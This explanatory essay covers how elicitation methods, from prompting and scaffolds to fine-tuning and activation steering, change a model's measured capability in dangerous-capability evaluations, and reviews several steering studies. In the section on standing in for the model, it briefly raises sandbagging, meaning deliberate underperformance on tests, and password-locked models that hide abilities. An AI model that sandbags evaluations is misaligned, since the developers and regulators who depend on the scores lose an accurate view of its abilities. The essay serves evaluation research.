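# Variation in elicitation success across tasks and what it means for dangerous-capability evaluations

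## What capability evaluations measure and what elicitation adds

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping a person produce a pathogen, breaking into computer networks, or working for long periods without human supervision. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a model needs added safeguards.

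A model's score on a capability evaluation depends on the model and also on how evaluators word the task, which tools they supply, how much text they let the model write, and whether they train it further. Elicitation is any procedure that aims to bring out a model's best performance on a task. Its success varies by task, and a method that doubles a model's score on one kind of task may do nothing on another. A set of evaluations can therefore come close to measuring a model's full ability in one field and fall well short in another, and evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone which fields are underestimated.

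### The models and the test

Evaluators test language models at three stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It has a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to answer questions, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question, as exam papers do. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and good replies, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. This stage usually also teaches the model to refuse some requests. A thinking model has had more training, typically reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and writes out long reasoning before it answers. Three such models can share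 most of their knowledge and still get very different scores on the same test.

A capability evaluation has four steps. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would let people with no security training break into company networks. (The figures are invented.)

1. Choose a risk metric, the quantity in the world that matters. Here it is the number of successful break-ins per year by untrained people who use the model. Nobody can measure that before release.
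2. Build a proxy task that resembles the real one and is safe to run. The developer picks 40 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text.
3. Elicit. The developer tries several prompts, gives the model a command line, and allows it more and more text per attempt. The best arrangement solves 24 of the 40.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy to the risk metric. Real networks have defenders who might notice an intruder, which pulls the estimate down. A patient criminal can try hundreds of companies, which pushes it up.

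An error in elicitation carries over into the extrapolation. If a better tool would have brought the model to 36 exercises, the developer's reasoning about defenders and patient criminals starts from the wrong number, however careful it is. Readers therefore need to know the conditions under which a result was obtained. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the tested system's identity (its name, version, architecture and any fine-tuning) from its operational context, which includes the access method, sampling settings, tools and token or query limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, finds that they typically omit much of this information. It argues that a claim made without the elicitation details applies only to the configuration tested.

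### The methods, from light to heavy

The list below runs roughly in order of how far each method intervenes.

1. Prompts. The evaluator rewords the request, asks for step-by-step reasoning, or suggests splitting the task into parts.
2. Worked examples in the prompt, or few-shot prompting. A handful of solved cases precede the real one. Their effect lasts only as long as they stay in the prompt.
3. Activation steering. While a model runs, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, its activations. The evaluator adds a chosen list, the steering vector, to them. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they were.
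4. Scaffolds and token budgets. A scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can run a command, read the result and try again. The token budget is the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. Drawing many answers and keeping the best one belongs here too, as does having several copies of a model criticise each other's work.
5. Supervised fine-tuning. The evaluator changes the weights by training the model to reproduce demonstrations of the task.
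6. Reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. It needs no demonstrations and can go on for a very long time.

Some writers call everything on this list "steering", since each method pushes a model toward some behaviour. Here the word means activation steering only.

Institutions name different elicitation methods. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing latent abilities after training. Its examples include prompts, scaffolds and groups of cooperating models, none of which changes the model's weights. The institute compares the possible gains to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's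 safety framework that also includes fine-tuning on the ability being tested. Two organisations could therefore each follow a different one of these documents faithfully and report different capabilities for the same model.

### Capability, gap and uplift

Any definition has to begin with what counts as the model. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a philosophical study by Harding and Sharadin, identifies a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. It treats the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token, hidden instructions and content filters as background conditions. Harding and Sharadin regard this as largely a convention, under which fine-tuning produces a different model. The definitions here instead use *m* for the model as the evaluator received it and treat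 later training as part of the elicitation method, so that one formula covers the whole list.

Let S(m, t, e, b) be the score of model m on task t under elicitation method e with budget b, where the budget may include tokens, attempts, training examples and staff time. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so S varies from run to run. Write S̄ for its expected value, and let A be a stated set of method-and-budget pairs. Then:

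- capability: C(m, t; A) = the maximum of S̄(m, t, e, b) over all pairs (e, b) in A
- elicitation gap: C(m, t; A) − the measured score
- uplift of method e over a baseline method e₀: S̄(m, t, e, b) − S̄(m, t, e₀, b)

An invented model on capture-the-flag exercises shows how much hangs on A. The table gives its expected scores.

| Method | 100,000 tokens | 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 15% | 18% |
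| Scaffold with a command line | 25% | 48% |
| Same scaffold, after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved exercises | 40% | 70% |

Say the evaluators ran the scaffold with 100,000 tokens and measured 25%. If A holds only the plain prompt and the scaffold at that budget, the model's capability is 25% and the gap is zero. Allow 2 million tokens and the capability becomes 48%, with a gap of 23 points. Allow fine-tuning as well and the figures are 70% and 45 points. Nothing about the model changed between these answers. Uplift moves too: the scaffold adds 10 points over the plain prompt at the small budget and 30 at the large one. (A plot of score against token budget is a capability curve, and its shape differs a good deal between kinds of task.)

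One might hope to escape the dependence on A by letting it contain everything. That makes the notion empty. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. It has some tiny chance of producing any text whatever, so with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker it would pass every test. The arithmetic of repeated attempts appears in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), which treats capability as the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds:

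1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single try.

If a model's chance of answering a question correctly on each try, p, is 1%, its chance of at least one correct answer is 63% in a hundred tries and more than 99% in five hundred. To exclude lucky guesses, the paper counts a question as within a model's range only if p exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

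Using an expected score is also a choice, because one average can hide two quite different models. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a constructed example of ten tasks with four attempts at each. One model solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. Another solves nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four. Both can do nine tasks, but only the first does them reliably. That difference matters little to an intruder who can retry without penalty, but a lot to someone who gets a single chance. The notation handles this through b. When b allows four attempts, S can count a task as solved if any of them works.

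Not everyone would define capability as a maximum. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark score already presupposes some theory of what being capable means. The default is classical test theory, a model from human testing in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. AI systems break the assumption, because their errors shift systematically with phrasing, settings and context. Jo and Wilson therefore write the score on item i as

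φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the underlying capability, s the shift due to phrasing, r the shift due to settings such as sampling temperature, g the shift due to context such as a system prompt, and εᵢ plain noise. In their worked treatment of phrasing, they recover θ by assuming that the shifts cancel over all the natural ways of putting the question. A model that scores 40, 50 and 60% under three equally natural phrasings then has a capability of 50%. Under the maximum it has 60%. A firm choosing a customer-service model probably wants the average, since its customers will not optimise their wording. For dangerous capabilities the maximum is the better choice, because a determined attacker will look for the phrasing that works.

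Capability can also be defined without reference to any set of methods. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts capability as performance over a stated range of inputs with capability as a computation inside the network. Under the second definition, a model can add if some circuit in it can add, even if nothing ever activates that circuit. The two definitions can disagree about password-locked models, which researchers train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the model scores low, although the computation may well be there. The internal definition is appealing because it gives one answer per model, but applying it requires finding the circuit, which researchers have done for certain specific capabilities. An evaluator running a list of cyber exercises before a release date has to rely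 on scores.

Trying some of the methods in A and taking the best result shows only that the model can do at least that much, which is a lower bound on its capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI for offensive hacking, concludes that providers should publish their results as lower bounds, with the elicitation conditions attached. A developer who wants to claim an upper bound also has to argue that the untried methods would not have added much.

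### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do; a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. More capability never hurts: the chance of success rises steadily with ability θ, along the curve σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how steep the curve is, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. For a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

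σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ)),

and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of an ideal band. Move the upper limit off to infinity and the capability formula comes back.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the sure $10, though either may be able to work out that the 50% chance pays most on average. The researchers tested six families of models, pushing their tendencies in both directions. A propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The propensities were mild (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and making claims about things they do not know), and the researchers wrote easy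 questions so that ability would not get in the way. They did not test how well the method carries over to tendencies such as deception.

A raw score S mixes capability and propensity, because a refusal earns zero just as an inability does. Elicitation for a capability evaluation tries to remove propensity from the score, for instance with a prompt that gets past refusals. The same prompt would ruin an evaluation of how often the model refuses. Both kinds of evaluation are useful, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Code of Practice says evaluators should consider propensities.

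### Standing in for a misuser, or for the model itself

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities elicit for two reasons, and each calls for its own set A.

Evaluators are often worried about human misuse, so they prompt, scaffold or fine-tune the model as a criminal or a hostile state might. Whether they did enough depends on how their skill and resources compare with the attacker's. If a team has more skill, time and computing power than any lone attacker, its results credibly bound what lone attackers could do with the model, but not what a state laboratory could do. According to the AI Security Institute, such actors vary in their technical skill at elicitation, their access to computing power, and whether they know the field well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers. The safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise ties the developer's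 effort to the resources of the actors in its threat models. The assessors scored that part of the framework at 75% and asked the developer to specify what resources it assumes those actors have. If the developer publishes the weights, A keeps growing after release, because outsiders invent better scaffolds and training methods and nobody can take the model back.

The other worry is what the model might do when no one has asked for harm. A model working inside a company will meet situations that no tester tried, and might, for example, slip a flaw into the code it writes. Evaluators need a stand-in that does at least as well in the test as the real model would in use. The real model may do worse in tests because of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), a trained aversion to harmful tasks, or a habit of writing what a human would write when it could do better. Developers can prompt a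 "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with every request, or fine-tune on the dangerous task so that training penalises any holding back. They can use methods unavailable to ordinary users of a closed model because the aim is not to imitate a user. Since there is also no attacker to imitate, comparing staff and budgets can't show whether the elicitation was good enough. The evaluators have to argue that their training would have removed whatever was keeping the score down, which is much harder to check because it depends on how neural networks learn.

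### Harding and Sharadin on trying

The definition of capability as a maximum is incomplete without a rule that excludes from A any prompt containing the answer, because such a prompt would always get the highest score. Harding and Sharadin's account can provide that rule.

As they understand it, the working view among AI researchers is that a model can do something if it reliably does it under some set of background conditions. They think this view, which is closely related to taking the maximum over A, is too generous. A model told to output 57 whatever the question is will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Memorising test questions creates the same false impression of ability on a larger scale, and they cite a finding that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect problems.

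Their remedy adds a condition, so that a model has an ability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call such an output "trying" as shorthand, without implying that the model has a will. Their behavioural test for trying is that the output should change when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters to the task. The 57 case fails this test because the answer is still 57 when 24 replaces 23. An evaluator following their protocol runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and measures how often the rest succeed.

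Elicitation methods can make a model more likely to try a task or more likely to succeed when it tries. One reading of worked examples in the prompt is that they partly serve to get the model to try the intended task rather than another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance of success once the model is trying. RLHF makes a model try harmful tasks less often but mostly doesn't change how often it succeeds when it tries, which would explain why a well-chosen prompt can recover so much performance. If a model never succeeds without trying, its score is the chance that it tries times the chance that it succeeds when it does. A model that tries on 5% of questions and succeeds on 80% of those scores 4%. A prompt that makes it try every time would raise the score to 80%, while a method that makes every attempt succeed, without making it try more often, would raise it only to 5%. Two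 models with the same low score can therefore respond very differently to the same method, and so can one model on two tasks.

Harding and Sharadin raise the main objection to their own account. If RLHF worked perfectly, no prompt could ever get the model to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Philosophers have raised this objection to conditional accounts of human ability since the 1960s. One possible fix is to require that some action be practically open to the model, and that the model would do the thing in question if it tried that action. How open an action is would depend on how probable the relevant text is, so the account would again need a probability threshold.

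The case is less puzzling relative to a stated set A. If A contains only prompts, the perfectly trained model scores zero and lacks the capability. If A contains fine-tuning, the model may well have it, since Harding and Sharadin note that even fine-tuning with no hostile purpose easily undoes RLHF. The intuition that the ability has gone seems to come from picturing a user who can only prompt the model, and it would mislead a developer about to publish the weights.

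A more sceptical objection is that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless a theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Some scientists hold this view because people readily see minds where there are none. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, restates the rule as a precise claim about how confidence in an ability should depend on behaviour and theory. Harding and Sharadin concede part of the point. They accept that no behavioural test can separate two abilities that always give the same outputs, and that settling what best explains an output may require looking inside the network. For dangerous capabilities, the objection matters mainly when evaluators extrapolate from a test to new tasks. If a model breaks into a practice computer by recalling a published solution, the break-in is real, but the model will probably fail on a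 network that nobody has written about.

### Eliciting or teaching

Suppose a model fails a task, the evaluators intervene, and then it succeeds. They may have uncovered an ability or created one.

When a model succeeds at a task after seeing a single demonstration in its prompt, it probably already had the ability. A page of text can hardly teach a skill like finding flaws in software, but it can show what the evaluator wants and in what format. The exception is a task whose whole difficulty lies in one fact that the demonstration reveals, such as the rule of an invented cipher. Evaluators could detect this by testing the model on problems that the demonstration does not help to solve.

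If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning on a thousand demonstrations, it is less certain that it already had the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that success is indirect evidence of prior ability if the fine-tuning took very little compute compared with the original training, and that the compute needed might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. This is sensible, but a thousand demonstrations of 500 words each total half a million words, as much as several textbooks, which is enough to teach a procedure outright. Better evidence comes from checking which tasks improve. Suppose the demonstrations cover three types of exercise. The training mostly elicited a general ability if scores also rise on ten other types, but it probably taught the exercises if scores rise only on those three. Evaluators who want to elicit abilities without teaching them can keep the training tasks unlike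 the test tasks, but a model that underperforms only on the test tasks may then continue to do so.

Long reinforcement learning is the hardest case to classify as either eliciting a capability or creating one. One reason to call it eliciting is that the evaluators supply no demonstrations, so every success that training reinforces came from the model. The label fits well enough if the model's success rate rises from 1% to 80%, because five hundred tries before training would almost certainly have produced a success, and training made success dependable. It fits less well if the job has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The model then completes the whole job about once in a thousand tries, and training that raises each step to 95% raises the whole to about 60%. Before training, the model could do every step but almost never finished the job. *New Skills or Sharper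 Primitives?* (2026) would settle such cases with a threshold, counting a task as feasible for a model if the chance of success clears a set margin, so that the model can solve it reliably within a finite compute budget. Whether reinforcement learning created the capability or elicited it then depends on the margin and the budget, and I see no deeper fact that separates the two.

For misuse, it hardly matters whether training revealed an ability or taught it. If an attacker can obtain the thousand demonstrations, the score after training is the relevant one. The distinction matters more for claims about what a model already contains, and activation steering is better evidence for those claims than heavy training. A steering vector doesn't change the weights and adds far less information than a thousand demonstrations, so when it turns failure into success across many different problems, the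 model probably already had most of the ability.

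## Why activation steering works on some tasks and fails on others

When activation steering succeeds, the model probably had most of the ability already. Failure is common and harder to interpret. A steering vector brings Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model to 89% on forming the past tense of English verbs, but a vector made the same way gets it to only 3% on spelling words backwards. The 3% alone doesn't show whether the model cannot reverse words or the vector was a poor one.

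### Making and applying a steering vector

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the token's activation and adds its own contribution before the next layer takes over. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made function vectors (steering vectors taken from worked examples) for twelve simple tasks. For the past tense, the recipe is:

1. Pick a template, such as "The past tense of X is", and 15 verbs to put in it.
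2. Write two prompts for each verb. One starts with five solved cases in the same template, and the other is bare.
3. Run the model on all 30 prompts and record the activation h of the last token at a chosen layer.
4. Average the activations with examples, average those without, and subtract: v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples).
5. Give the model a bare prompt with a new verb. At the chosen layer, replace h with h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

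Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand, and its average was (3, 1) with examples and (1, 0) without. Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1). If a new verb gives h = (0.5, 0.2) and α is 1.5, the steered activation is h + αv = (3.5, 1.7).

The verbs and the template appear in both averages, so most of their effect cancels, leaving mainly the change that the five examples made in the model's processing. The same v goes into every prompt, so it can't contain the past tenses of fifty different verbs, and the model itself must supply the answers when steering works.

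No formula gives the right layer or the right α, so researchers search for them. An α that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large overwhelms the rest of the activation and spoils the text. Nadaf tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 at many layers and reported the best result. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) instead chose the layer using a tenth of their data, set aside for this. They found that nearly the same layer was best for many behaviours, and used layer 13 for every behaviour in one model and layer 21 in another.

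Holding out data for the final test is safer. Nadaf tested each template on 50 prompts under more than a hundred combinations of layer and strength. If a vector's true success rate were 2% at every setting, the best of a hundred independent settings would typically score about 8% by chance. This effect hardly changes a score of 90%, but it makes scores near zero look better than they are.

### Twelve tasks on six models

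Nadaf steered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. Every task had eight templates. Before running any model, Nadaf wrote down a predicted range for each task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the templates.

| Task | Predicted | Mean of six models | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 30–50 | 96 | 85–100 |
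| Past tense | 35–55 | 91 | 82–98 |
| English to Spanish | 25–50 | 86 | 80–91 |
| Opposite | 45–60 | 81 | 74–88 |
| Capital of a country | 40–65 | 67 | 24–98 |
| First letter of a word | 5–20 | 63 | 36–78 |
| Colour of an object | 30–55 | 57 | 36–72 |
| Hypernym | 25–45 | 51 | 8.5–90 |
| Upper case | 0–5 | 47 | 3–87 |
| Synonym | 20–40 | 43 | 14–68 |
| Word reversal | 0–8 | 13 | 3–39 |
| Reversing a sentence's sentiment | 0–5 | 11 | 5–20 |

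Nadaf designed the tasks but could not tell in advance which ones would respond to steering. All twelve means lie above the predicted range, and Nadaf counts six of the predictions as falsified. Two of those six were for tasks on which steering was meant to fail. Nadaf had expected steering to fail on tasks involving single letters, but it put words into upper case 41 to 87% of the time on Llama and Gemma, though almost never on Mistral.

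A hypernym is the name of a category, as "animal" is for "dog". This task divides the models most sharply, with 8.5% on base Llama and 90.2% on base Gemma. The likely reason is visible in how the models do when the examples simply stay in the prompt:

| Model and task | Bare prompt | Five examples in the prompt | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama, past tense | 50% | 96% | 89% |
| Base Llama, capitals | 8% | 84% | 67% |
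| Base Llama, upper case | 7% | 86% | 41% |
| Base Llama, hypernyms | 4% | 9% | 8.5% |
| Base Gemma, hypernyms | 21% | 92% | 90% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama, word reversal | 5% | 47% | 19% |
| Instruction-tuned Gemma, first letter | 41% | 15% | 75% |

Examples raised Gemma's score on hypernyms by 71 points and Llama's by 5. A function vector summarizes what the examples changed, so Llama's vector had little improvement to reproduce. This explains much of the variation between tasks, but not all of it. For upper case, the vector recovered less than half of the improvement from examples.

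Nadaf instead stresses that, across the twelve tasks, a model's steered score correlates with its score on bare prompts (r = 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). Nadaf takes this to confirm that function vectors redirect existing abilities and do not teach new ones. That conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is weak support for it, because a vector that did nothing would leave every score unchanged and give r = 1. Uplift over the bare prompt follows no such simple pattern. On base Llama, the largest uplift, 59 points, came on capitals, where the bare prompt scored only 8%, so a low score without steering is a poor reason to expect steering to fail.

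The template's wording also mattered. On base Llama, the vector for opposites scored 92% with the template "Given the word X, the antonym is" and 10% with "X has the opposite meaning of". For plurals, six templates reached 100% and one reached 16%. A vector made with a good template kept most of its effect when Nadaf used it with another template. The score fell by less than 10 points on eight of the nine tasks where base Llama responded to steering at all. But an evaluator who starts with a bad template will still get a bad vector, and may wrongly attribute the failure to the model.

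The study is by one independent researcher and covers only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, answers of a few tokens, and one way of making vectors. The scoring is also lenient, since an answer counts as correct if the expected text appears anywhere in the output. On the first-letter task, a model could pass by repeating the word, which may be why steering seems to beat worked examples there by such a wide margin. These problems might explain differences of ten points between tasks, but the difference between plurals and word reversal, for example, is too large for them to explain away.

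### Steerability and inputs pushed the wrong way

Two years earlier, Tan and colleagues had asked how reliably steering works from one input to the next. They steered tendencies, not skills, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, and made their vectors by contrasting two answers to the same question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that uses the same method, gives the example of a question that offers $10 now or $100 after a week. To make a vector for short-sightedness, the researcher records the activation after the short-sighted answer, subtracts the activation after the patient one, and averages these differences over many questions.

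Their measure of success uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. For a question with a short-sighted answer y₊ and a patient answer y₋, let

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋).

Tan and colleagues computed the average m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the points. Steerability is the slope of that line. If the average m rises steadily from −2 to 1 as the strength goes from −1.5 to 1.5, the steerability is 1. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means it pushes m in the opposite direction from the one intended.

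They also computed the slope for each question separately. For several of the 40 behaviours, the vector pushed nearly half of the questions in the wrong direction. An average can easily hide this. If m rises by 3 on two thirds of the questions and falls by 2 on the rest, the average still rises by 1.3. This is consistent with Nadaf's finding that steering almost never lowers a model's average score on a task, because Nadaf reports only averages.

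Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the desired answer was equally often A and B, or yes and no, but many vectors still worked better when the desired answer had one particular label. Such a vector has partly captured "answer B", for example, along with the intended tendency. The favoured label differed between behaviours, and much of the variation remained unexplained after they accounted for the labels.

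Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 were largely also easy to steer in Qwen 1.5, which has twice as many parameters and comes from another developer (rank correlation 0.77). The correlation fell to 0.59 when the prompts contained extra instructions that the vectors had not been made for.

This seems to conflict with the hypernym results, which ranged from 8.5% to 90% on the same task depending on the model. The results probably differ because the two studies steered different things. Any chat model can pick A or B, so results on the multiple-choice questions depend little on competence and mostly on how clearly the questions express a tendency. Naming a category takes a skill that the models had, or could show, to different degrees. The function-vector results are therefore more relevant to capability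 evaluations, and they give no reason to assume that a task that responds to steering in one model will respond in another.

### Why some directions work

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations. They steered Llama 2 on 36 of the same multiple-choice datasets, making each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others. Steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and on 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work well on.

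One is agreement in direction. Each question gives its own difference between the activations for the two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Agreement is the cosine similarity between a single difference d and the vector v,

cos(d, v) = (d · v) / (‖d‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Take two questions with differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.98 with it. Now take (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average is again (1, 0), but the similarity drops to 0.45, and the vector no longer describes either question well. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way.

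The other property is separability. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two averages, one for the desired answers and one for the undesired ones. They measured separability with the discriminability index d′, which is the distance between the two clusters of activations relative to their spread. The clusters were tight and distinct in datasets that steered well but overlapped in those that steered badly. The two properties tend to occur together, so the data do not show which matters more.

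Both fit one account of why steering fails. Steering shifts the model's activations a by the same amount whatever the input, a ↦ a + λs, where s is the vector and λ the strength. That can work if the model represents the behaviour as one direction. If the representation is curved, or if the model represents what people call one behaviour as several different things, no single shift will suit every input. Braun argues in the thesis that this mismatch makes steering unreliable. The evidence is consistent with that, but it is correlational and comes from one model and one question format.

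In two studies, the similarity between finished vectors revealed little about how well they steered. Braun and colleagues made vectors for the same behaviour with seven kinds of prompt. The vectors' similarities to one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. Nadaf found that the similarity between the vectors from two templates barely predicted whether one would work on the other's prompts. The task accounted for 40 to 58% of the variation in success, and similarity added at most 1.1 percentage points. The eight vectors for word reversal were more similar to one another than those for any other task, but were among the least effective. A consistent direction can mark a prompt as a word-reversal prompt without enabling the model to reverse the word.

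Evaluators could check agreement and separability with little effort before they steer anything. If the values are low, a single vector is likely to fail, but evaluators still would not know whether the model has the ability.

### The same methods on 36 models

Most early papers on steering reported results for only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their eleven tasks covered opposites, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages.

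They used two methods, both different from Nadaf's. Their function vectors are sums of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Their task vectors replace the activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt that contains examples. The baseline was each model's score with five examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of model–task pairs in which the best setting recovered at least a given fraction of that score.

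| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

After the search over layer, strength and number of heads, 52% of pairs recovered 90%, up from 20%, so much of the apparent brittleness came from using settings that earlier researchers had found on other models. But 24% of pairs were still below half of the five-example score, and these figures are generous because Da Silva and colleagues used the best setting in every case.

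On the capitals task, steering had no effect on one Mistral model until the vector combined 128 attention heads, a tenth of the total, and performance kept improving up to 512. The original method was based on the assumption that a few heads produce most of the effect. Instruction-tuned models responded better than base models to function vectors but worse to task vectors, so further training did not consistently make steering more or less effective.

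Da Silva and colleagues could not explain the differences between models. They compared architectures and found no pattern apart from some odd behaviour in one Gemma model. They suggested that the amount and quality of training data might matter, but could not test this. An evaluator with a new model therefore has to search from scratch.

### Absent ability or failed intervention

When steering fails, the model may lack the ability, or the intervention may have failed to elicit it. The figures from Da Silva and colleagues are the best evidence that steering often fails to elicit abilities the model has. They compare steering with the same model's performance when given examples, so low recovery on a task the model does well cannot mean that the ability is missing. In one of Nadaf's cases, instruction-tuned Llama reversed 47% of words with five examples and 19% when steered, so the vector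 failed to elicit most of the ability the model showed with examples.

The two studies also got different results on translation. Da Silva and colleagues found that many models responded poorly to steering when translating from English into another language. Nadaf used a different method and got 80 to 91% on English to Spanish from all six models. An evaluator who tried only vectors built from attention heads might have concluded that some of those models couldn't translate.

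A steering failure is harder to interpret when examples fail too, because the model may still have the ability. Base Llama named the right category 9% of the time with five examples and 8.5% when steered, but steering reached 40% with one template written like a line of code. The instruction-tuned version averaged 41%, and 84% with its best template. Instruction tuning is unlikely to have taught Llama facts such as that a dog is an animal, so the base model probably had much of the knowledge but rarely produced it in the form the test required.

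A rough calculation shows how much a failure should count. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and that steering never works when the ability is absent. Count any recovery below half of the five-example score as a failure. By the figures from Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors then fail on 53% of the pairs where the ability is present if the evaluator uses the original settings, and on 24% after a search. The probability that the model has the ability after a failed attempt is

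0.53 / (0.53 + 1) ≈ 35% with the original settings, and 0.24 / (0.24 + 1) ≈ 19% after a search.

When a thorough attempt to elicit an ability fails, that is real evidence that the model lacks it, and much stronger evidence than a quick attempt gives. These numbers apply to one-word tasks. Nobody knows the failure rate for a task such as finding a flaw in a large program, and if it is higher, a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. Researchers can measure such rates directly only on models whose ability they know beforehand, such as password-locked models.

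### What decoding can add

One way to separate the two readings is to look for the answer inside the model. Nadaf used the logit lens, which takes the activation at an intermediate layer and converts it into token scores using the model's own final step. The right answer counts as decoded if it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Nadaf counted a task as decodable on a model if the answer was decoded for more than 10% of prompts at the best layer, and as steerable if steering succeeded on more than 10%.

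Among 72 pairs of model and task, Nadaf found 10 where steering worked although the lens found next to nothing, and only 3 where the answer could be decoded but steering failed to bring it out. Steering had been expected to fail where the answer could not be decoded, and also on some tasks where it could. The most striking case was capitals on base Llama, where steering reached 88% with the best template, while the lens never decoded more than 5.6%.

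This may be because the lens read the unsteered model on bare prompts. If a bare prompt does not get the model to name a capital, the model may never work out the answer, and there is nothing for the lens to find. The ability to get from country to capital is in the weights, but something has to trigger it. Nadaf's other tests support this view. When Nadaf put the vectors themselves through the lens, the output was mostly meaningless word fragments, even for tasks on which steering exceeded 90%. The vectors also worked best at early layers, and the answers became readable a median of 12 layers later. Nadaf concludes that a function vector acts like an instruction to perform a task and does not contain the answer.

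A stronger claim in the study is doubtful. Nadaf also applied the lens to base Llama after steering and found the capital in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. But at the last layer, the lens shows the model's output, so if the model is about to produce "Paris", the lens must show "Paris" there. The most likely explanation is that the scoring differed, with steering earning credit for an answer anywhere in the first five tokens and the lens only for the first token. If so, some of the gap between steering and decoding comes from the measurement. The study also gives the number of steerable but undecodable pairs as 10 in one place and 14 in another. Its results for Spanish translation on base Mistral contradict its claim that steering always matches or beats the lens, because the lens decoded every answer and steering reached 92%.

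Better decoders helped with some pairs. Correcting for differences of scale between layers made only 1 of 14 undecodable pairs decodable. Nadaf then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the answer from the activations, and tested it on words that were not in its training data. A second probe, trained on shuffled answers, controlled for guessing. The first probe predicted the answer in 5 of the 10 pairs.

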